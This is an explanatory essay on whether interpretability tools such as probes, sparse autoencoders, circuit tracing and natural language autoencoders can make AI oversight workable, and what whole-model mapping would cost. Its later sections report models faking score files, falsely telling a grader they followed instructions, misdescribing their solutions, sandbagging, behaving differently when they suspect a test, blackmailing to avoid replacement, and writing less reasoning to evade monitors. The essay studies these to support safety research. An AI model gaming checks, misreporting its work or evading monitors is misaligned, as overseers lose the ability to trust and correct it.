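# Whether interpretability is achievable for AI safety, given its computational cost

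## Interpretability tools and the argument that they can make AI safer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Its main subject today is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers mostly check such a model from the outside, by testing it and reading what it writes. Interpretability researchers build tools that also read the model's internal states, hoping to find what its behaviour does not show, such as a hidden aim or an unspoken recognition that a conversation is a test. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that the field's goals include monitoring models for signs of danger and predicting how they will act in new situations. They judge that the field still has a considerable distance to go on most of its goals.

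How realistic the hope is depends on what the tools can do, what they cost to run, and how much one asks of them.

### What there is to read

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Those lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately, using many small units called neurons. Both steps add their results to the running list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update as a plain sum:

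list after the layer = list before it + attention result + feed-forward result

An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine what it writes next.

Each layer changes the list according to the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts repeatedly during training to improve the model's predictions. After training, the weights stay the same across conversations, while the activations change with every sentence.

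*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from its training text. The answer is "Austin" either way, and the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so any trace of the intermediate step would be found only in the model's activations.

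Nobody can settle the matter by reading the model like a program. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that in ordinary software, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it (Amodei, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025). Nobody wrote the Texas step. Amodei borrows the researcher Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers design the training process and the mechanisms come out of it. A developer can print every weight and activation, but the numbers come without names or comments.

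Most neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, rather than each standing for one concept. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. On this hypothesis, each concept is its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. Amodei's essay treats superposition almost as an established fact, while *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously calls it one supposed reason that neurons respond to unrelated things.

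Researchers also can't simply look for the procedure a human would follow. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned a kind of addition in which the count starts again after reaching a maximum, as on a clock. Its method used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

### Four ways of reading an activation

A **probe** is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to detect one property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To look for Texas in the Dallas sentence, a researcher would collect sentences that involve Texas without naming it and others that involve other states, record the activations for both sets, and fit the coefficients that best separate them. The probe would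 then score the activation at the final "is".

Tests of this kind do find unstated intermediate steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used probes to look for the unnamed entities in questions that take up to four steps. The activation at the last token before the answer held information about all the entities the answer required. Guessing would have been right 1% of the time. But a probe finds only the property its maker thought of, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it detects correlation. A "Texas" probe could fire because the model associates Dallas with Texas, whether or not it uses Texas to reach Austin.

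**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts with no list of properties to look for. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction in the space of activations, and each a is the strength of that direction at this token. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few entries, called latents, describe any one activation. A person or another AI model then labels each latent by reading the passages on which it is strongest. One of Amodei's examples is a feature for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating".

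Ideally, the Dallas sentence would activate latents for Dallas, Texas and capital cities. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a feed-forward step's output from its input. They kept only the most influential features behind "Austin", which left 42, and a language model sorted these into named groups.

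Circuit tracing tries to show which of a model's active features led to which others, since a list of active features does not show this. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's feed-forward steps with transcoder features, calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one for a single prompt, and prune the weak links. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

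For the Dallas sentence, the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from "Texas" and "capital" together to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut, so the model seems to have used both routes. They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a probe's score, because changing the supposed intermediate step changed the answer as expected if the model works in two steps.

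*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar two-step circuitry in another model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Patel and colleagues found the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions about state and national capitals. The method still has large gaps. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why information moved from one word to another, and it includes "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to capture. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

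Even the neat order of the steps may hold only for easy examples. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested longer chains of facts and found that the final answer often became readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate facts it supposedly depends on.

The newest tools describe activations in English, without a dictionary or a graph. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the method, which trains the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Given the activation at the end of the Dallas sentence, an NLA would return a few short paragraphs, and a researcher would check whether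 they mention Texas. With an activation oracle, the method described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researcher could ask directly which state the activation concerns.

Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test on a prompt similar to the Dallas sentence, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens's list partway through the layers. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

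NLAs' plain-English descriptions are convenient and easy to believe, but NLAs confabulate, producing fluent statements that are false. Even a true statement may claim more than anyone has tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection to descriptions in which a model "believes" it is being tested. Such descriptions become more common when researchers make a prompt look more like a test, but the same would happen if the activation merely registered that the prompt looked artificial. The equivalent worry is modest for the Dallas sentence, because a researcher can swap Texas for California and check whether the answer changes to Sacramento. Researchers have no equivalent answer to check for a belief about being tested.

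### The argument for safety

The case for using these tools in the oversight of advanced AI rests on five premises.

1. A model's internal states hold information relevant to safety that its outputs, including its written reasoning, do not reveal.
2. Developers can afford to read those states, on the models and at the volume that matter.
3. The tools cover enough of the model that a serious problem is unlikely to sit in the part nobody has examined.
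4. The readings are reliable: an alarming one usually means a real problem, and a clean one usually means there is none.
5. The tools will reach this standard before people have to make the decisions that depend on them.

If all five hold, people deciding whether to train, release or restrict a model can base part of that decision on what the tools find inside it.

Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of this case. It starts from the concern that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Talking to the model is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model could lie. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The wider debate also remains stuck because nobody can catch a model in a deceitful thought, so some people find the theoretical arguments for danger compelling and others find them laughable. Amodei expects that any "smoking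 gun" evidence of danger would most likely come from interpretability.

Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

Amodei argues that interpretability can provide a reliable check on a model's aims if it is kept independent of training. He compares it to a test set in machine learning, a collection of examples that developers hold back from training so that they can measure how well a model handles examples it hasn't seen. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for behaving well, which might produce a model that only appears to have good aims. A tool that played no part in the training gives a separate check. Developers should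 therefore be very hesitant to train a production model on the tool's readings, because once a model has learned to produce clean readings, those readings are no longer much evidence of its aims. This independence is a good reason to think that the readings add something to behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. The essay's main evidence for accuracy is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with help from interpretability tools.

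In his essay, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and advances in AI. He bets that interpretability will become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but says that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On that timeline the AI would arrive first, so he calls for more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China that might give researchers another year or two.

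In the essay, Amodei barely discusses how much computing power interpretability requires. He remarks that outsiders can research many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, but he doesn't address how much computation it would take to inspect a frontier model thoroughly or to monitor one in daily use.

### What "achievable" could mean

How strong the five premises need to be depends on the goal. People who argue about whether interpretability is achievable often have different goals in mind, of which there are at least three.

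The most ambitious goal of interpretability is a complete account of a model's mechanisms and how they fit together, and therefore of what the model would do on any input. Amodei has something like this in mind when he writes of an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model.

A second target is reliable detection of most problems. The tools must catch nearly all the important problems, including kinds that nobody thought to look for, but researchers don't need to understand how the model rhymes or adds. Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 is of this kind.

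The least demanding target is useful extra evidence. A tool meets it if it leads investigators to facts they would otherwise have missed or found later, and they can check those facts by other means. Patchy coverage is tolerable, and so are false readings if checking them takes few resources. Amodei also has this target in mind when he writes that the race is not all-or-nothing and that every advance helps.

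Sharkey and colleagues define understanding just as broadly. They count a network as understood if someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This definition covers very different levels of understanding. The tools could therefore be useful even if a complete account is out of reach, but one successful investigation does not show that they would catch most problems.

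Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder over five such conversations. In each one, its descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing it, and seldom mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, they read as if the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. A model might well form such guesses, because a writer's native language could help it predict text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses native language as a test case for this reason, and because a chatbot probably never learned to mention it.

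The researchers suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. The tool provided useful extra evidence by supplying a correct lead, although the proof came from the search.

An NLA's account is far from complete. It reads one layer at one token, and the NLAs in this study captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations they described. They show that "Russian" was present but not how the model arrived at it.

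Reliable detection is also some way off. The descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and the results depended on which layer of the model the researchers examined. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had trained to hide its motive of exploiting known errors in the system that scores its answers. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described some of the model's odd habits but never the motive behind them. An auditor who had picked the later layer would have had no warning that the motive was missing.

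### Three uses and their budgets

The Russian replies came up during checks before release, but the work resembled an investigation after an incident, because people were trying to explain something odd that had already happened. This use demands the least of the tools. The investigators already know which conversation to examine, and they can spend hours of expert time on a single prompt, as circuit tracing by hand requires. A wrong lead wastes an afternoon. But an investigation starts only after someone has noticed a problem, and a model that conceals its aims well may never give anyone a reason to start one.

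Continuous monitoring runs on live traffic, so the tool's computation recurs with every token the model handles. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation. An NLA may write several hundred tokens about a single activation, which is reasonable for a suspicious passage but hard to imagine for everything a popular model reads and writes. Probes are therefore more practical for monitoring, but they detect only what their makers anticipated. Errors also matter more in monitoring, because even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms across that much traffic.

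An audit before release requires an intermediate amount of computation. It covers one model over a limited period, so a developer can train new tools for that model and use the most compute-intensive ones on only a sample of conversations. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures. The edit was already visible in the transcript, but the lens gave a hint that it was more than a clumsy attempt at the task.

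Audits depend most on coverage and reliability, because auditors hope to find nothing wrong, and a tool that examines only a small part of the model may find nothing because it missed the problem. The number of times developers can usefully repeat an audit is also limited, for reasons unrelated to computing. Amodei imagines developers working like doctors, scanning the model, treating it and scanning it again. But each time they change the training in response to a scan, a little information about the test leaks into the model, and the next clean result is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Amodei advises treating the readings on important models like a hidden exam and not consulting them too often in a single training run.

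## What a model's internals show that its outputs do not

The first premise is that a model's internal states contain safety-relevant information that its outputs do not. The two main sources of evidence from outputs are the model's behavior in tests and the reasoning it writes before it acts, and both became less informative in 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test predicts real behaviour only if the model acts much the same way when nobody is testing it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, may act differently when tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment with an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered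 the rate only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line is a blunter hint than a well-made test would contain. But peralice's wider benchmark shows how easily a good score can mislead. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved this kind of cheating, and took the flagged runs for grading errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, reporting numbers that differed from those in its code.

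Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

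The 96% figure is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary work, since a cautious model might raise the possibility of a test everywhere. A model that considers whether something is a test also hasn't necessarily concluded that it is one. Still, the model may have behaved well in those runs because it suspected a test or because it normally behaves well, and the transcripts alone can't show which. The testers could at least see the suspicion in those runs, but if a model recognised a test and wrote nothing about it, the transcript would look like ordinary good behaviour.

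### Reasoning that goes unwritten

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reviews the other model's actions and the text in which it plans them, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

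Reading the chain of thought works well when the model needs to write out its steps to solve hard problems and has little control over what those steps reveal, but both conditions are weakening.

AISI gave models mathematics problems to answer without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

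For the second condition, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. A similar OpenAI measure, called controllability, rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor.

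The causes seem to be ordinary advances in how models are built and trained. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without written steps to better text prediction and to some changes in architecture. It links controllability to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and to training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. One relevant change in architecture is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Astra uses recurrent depth, and Forkast describes Astra's traces as much less legible than those of its predecessor.

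AISI had anticipated this in May 2026, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

These results do not yet show that models hide their plans in practice. AISI told the models to omit things in its omission test, and it has no figures on how often they do so unprompted. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI admitted a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be mostly confined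 to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

Even the reasoning a model writes down may be a poor guide to its internals. Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) later found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so.

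When Astra solves a 40-minute problem without writing out any working, the intermediate results exist only in its activations. This supports half of the first premise almost by definition, because the information is inside the model and missing from the output. The other half, that a tool can recover the information in a form people can use, needs experimental evidence.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

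The most relevant experiments so far use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), pairs of models that turn an activation into text and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to study. The first, called the target, stays frozen and supplies activations from a middle-to-late layer.

The second copy becomes the activation verbalizer. Its fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers replace the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description.

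The third copy becomes the activation reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, but not the original activation. A learned adjustment then turns its activation at the final token into an estimate of the original.

Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the guess is from the original:

reconstruction loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

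Here h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. The double bars and the square mean that one subtracts the lists number by number, squares each difference and adds up the results. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it to the share of variation captured:

share captured = 1 − (reconstruction loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation)

Suppose that always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15. The share captured is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%. A perfect copy would score 100%, and an NLA that did no better than guessing the average would score 0%.

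The reconstructor learns by supervised training, because each description is paired with the activation it should reproduce. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because its output is words, which can't be adjusted in small steps. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions receive a higher reward and become more likely.

An untrained verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start captures 30 to 40% of the variation, and reinforcement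 learning roughly doubles that.

The warm start also explains why the descriptions are in English. The loss depends only on how accurate the reconstruction is, so the two halves could invent a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

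The NLA learned its readable style of description during a warm start, from one model's guesses about what goes on inside another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When a description mentions a suspicion, for example, some of the psychological vocabulary may come from those guesses.

The descriptions can nevertheless reveal influences on behaviour that never appear in the output. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This produced odd answers more often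 than a random change did. The edit had not added the word "odd", so the descriptions had probably captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour is fragile, though, and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

In a more troubling case from training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its answer saying it had not. Its written reasoning contained nothing about this, but the NLA described the false line as a way to mislead a grader. Without the NLA, a reader could still have caught the false line by checking the code, but would have had less evidence about whether it was a mistake.

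### Test awareness that the model does not state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same tool to look for tests that Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so. From each transcript they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, excluding its calls to other software, and obtained a description for each. An AI grader decided whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted the model as aware in that transcript if at least one did. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

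Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often a model's internals showed signs of awareness that it was being tested. In tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, these signs appeared in 16% of transcripts, though the model never stated any such awareness. They appeared in 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of conversations from real users who had agreed to share them.

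The pattern was similar elsewhere. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In Anthropic's internal coding conversations, the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both conversations were about designing evaluations.

The researchers had no known answer to compare these figures with, so they made three changes that should raise or lower the model's recognition of a test and checked whether the NLA results changed in the expected direction.

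1. **Tests against real use.** They compared evaluation transcripts with real conversations, including some with harmful requests, which look more like safety tests. Awareness was higher on the evaluations.
2. **Steering.** They recorded activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and for a matching prompt that did not, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction while the model worked raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. This included evaluations on which the model never mentioned testing.
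3. **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. A formal multiple-choice question on identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The agreement across three quite different changes is decent evidence that the NLA picks up something related to testing. Only steering leaves the prompt's wording unchanged, so its result is some evidence that the NLA isn't merely registering artificial-looking text. But the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt about testing, so the result mostly confirms that the NLA can detect the direction they added.

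The measure also gives no reliable percentage. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model recognised a fifth of the tests, since sampling a different number of tokens would have given a different result. In one evaluation, where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own replacement, the NLA found less awareness than the model stated outright. The sample of 50 tokens often missed the few in which the model wrote about its suspicion, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. Because the NLA missed this suspicion in the only evaluation where the model's own words revealed it, a result that shows no awareness is hard to rely on.

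Anthropic's more recent audits also measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator reviewed each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored this effect from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

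cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates what the awareness changes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse, or take much the same course for a different reason. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

Researchers can estimate the effect by steering, which Anthropic had tried a year earlier. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), its researchers found directions inside the model associated with recognising that it was being tested, and suppressed them while the model went through safety scenarios. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The method is crude because suppressing a direction can disturb other things the model uses it for.

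peralice measured a similar effect on Fable 5.2 from the outside, with one added sentence. That works for making a model more certain that it is in a test. Making a suspicious model less certain is harder, since a tester can only write more realistic prompts and hope. Steering acts on the recognition itself, and this is one of the clearer advantages of having access to the activations.

### Auditing games

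The planted-flaw exercise that Amodei cites in support of interpretability is called an auditing game. Unlike a real audit, it has a known answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount how the team planted this motive. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reason for doing so.

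Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its motive. All three could study the model's internals and search its training data, whereas the team that failed could only talk to the model. It is unclear how much interpretability contributed to the three teams' success, because the training data contained documents that spelled out the whole scheme.

A later study by Bricken and colleagues, which used AI agents as auditors, strengthened the doubt. The agents could win with the help of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only if the SAE's own training data included the invented documents. The SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

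The 2026 game removed this advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. It could talk to the target, and in different runs it also had the NLA, the SAE or a search tool for the training data. The auditor won only if its report established that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models; listing odd habits was not enough.

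Anthropic reports that auditors without training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor prompted the target to show one of its habits, such as including chocolate in a recipe. The auditor then ran the NLA over the reply and found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the model's turn. The NLA helped auditors find the reason behind the habits but did not help them find more habits.

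A success rate of 12 to 15% is low, but a developer can run an automated auditor many times. If runs were independent, ten of them at 12% would give a 72% chance of at least one success, against 26% for ten runs at 3%. The difficulty would be recognising the one or two correct reports among the ten. A grader with the answer key did this in the game, but in a real audit someone would probably have to follow up each suggested motive.

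The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so it inherited some information about the fictitious study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its training drew out information the target already contained. It is hard to tell from the result alone whether the verbalizer decoded the motive from a particular activation or relied partly on this inherited information. An auditor looking for a lead can use the result in either case, and could build an NLA from a real model in the same way.

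### Whether simpler methods would do as well

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence against spending compute on internal readings. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, many searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA added nothing for these agents and sometimes seemed to distract them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and looked there first. The NLA did help those agents. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but never the motive that connected them.

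A tester could check for test awareness even more simply by showing the model its own transcript afterwards and asking whether it came from an evaluation. This needs no access to activations and takes almost no compute.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer both objections. Training-data search works in the game because someone wrote the incriminating documents and added them to the training data. In a real model, such data might be very rare, or the motive might not come from any particular documents. This is a fair point, but developers do hold their own training data, and searching it settled the case of the Russian replies.

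There are two reasons to distrust a model's answer to a follow-up question about what it recognised when it acted. A model that rereads the whole transcript may connect clues that it had not connected at the time, and so overstate what it had recognised. The verbalizer receives only a single activation, which may give it less room for new inferences, though this is speculative. A deceptive model could also lie in its answer, while the verbalizer is rewarded for capturing the activation and so has less incentive to repeat the lie.

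The point about honesty matters more, because the argument for interpretability rests on the possibility that a model is deceptive. But nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 would lie about this. If a model answers honestly, asking it might work nearly as well as reading its internals, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its answers might track its recognition. Comparing the two methods on the same transcripts would be more informative than either argument.

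In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), AISI tested whether methods that examine a model's outputs or its internals could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Sandbagging could make a model with dangerous abilities look harmless. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to work out which ones.

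The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods that used only outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. Probes on the activations were more promising, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make the probes inaccurate. Further training worked best. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it also improved some of the honest models. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, since the training brings out the ability either way, but it leaves unclear whether a model that improved had been holding back on purpose.

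## The cost of mapping a whole model

The auditing experiments read a small number of activations from a small number of conversations, which takes little compute. Mapping a whole model would take far more, because a full map would list the features at every layer, label them, and show how they combine into circuits. Whether a developer could afford one depends mostly on how many features the model has, which nobody knows.

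To map a whole model, a developer has to run it on a large body of text to collect activations, store those activations, train a dictionary for each layer, label the latents, and pay people to work out the circuits. Nearly all of the compute goes into training the dictionaries.

### Collecting activations and training dictionaries

A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. One pass through the text produces activations at every layer, so the computation needed to collect them doesn't depend on how many layers the developer wants to map.

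A sparse autoencoder for activations of d numbers has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each of its n latents is present, and a decoder, which adds the active latents back together. Each has about n × d parameters, which makes 2nd in total, so running the autoencoder on one activation takes about 4nd operations. Training also requires calculating how to adjust every parameter, which takes roughly another 8nd. For a model with L layers, the operations per token of text are:

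collecting activations ≈ 2N

training the dictionaries ≈ 12nd × L

For a single layer, the dictionary takes more compute than the collection when 12nd exceeds 2N, that is, when n > N/(6d). If the developer maps every layer, the same threshold applies to the total number of latents across all layers.

For a model with 27 billion parameters, 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, the threshold is about 840,000 latents in total, or 13,500 per layer, which is small for a dictionary. Suppose the developer trained the model on 14 trillion tokens and trains the dictionaries on 8 billion. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this one took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The compute figures below are relative to that total.

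| | One million latents per layer | One billion latents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Training the dictionaries | 1.4% | 14 times the model's training compute |
| The same with ideal sparse computation | 0.24% | 2.4 times the model's training compute |
| Parameters in the dictionaries | 667 billion | 667 trillion |

For every $10 million spent on compute to train the model, the smaller map would cost about $140,000 and the larger one about $140 million. Even the smaller map has about 25 times as many parameters as the model. It would cost less to train only because it would use 8 billion tokens, while the model used 14 trillion.

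The third row of the table depends on a saving that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI worked out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Only a few latents are active on any one token, so most of the arithmetic in a dense calculation is multiplication by zero, which their code skips. The encoder still has to score every latent to find the strongest, which takes 2 × n × d operations. The remaining steps take almost no compute, so the total falls by a factor of up to six.

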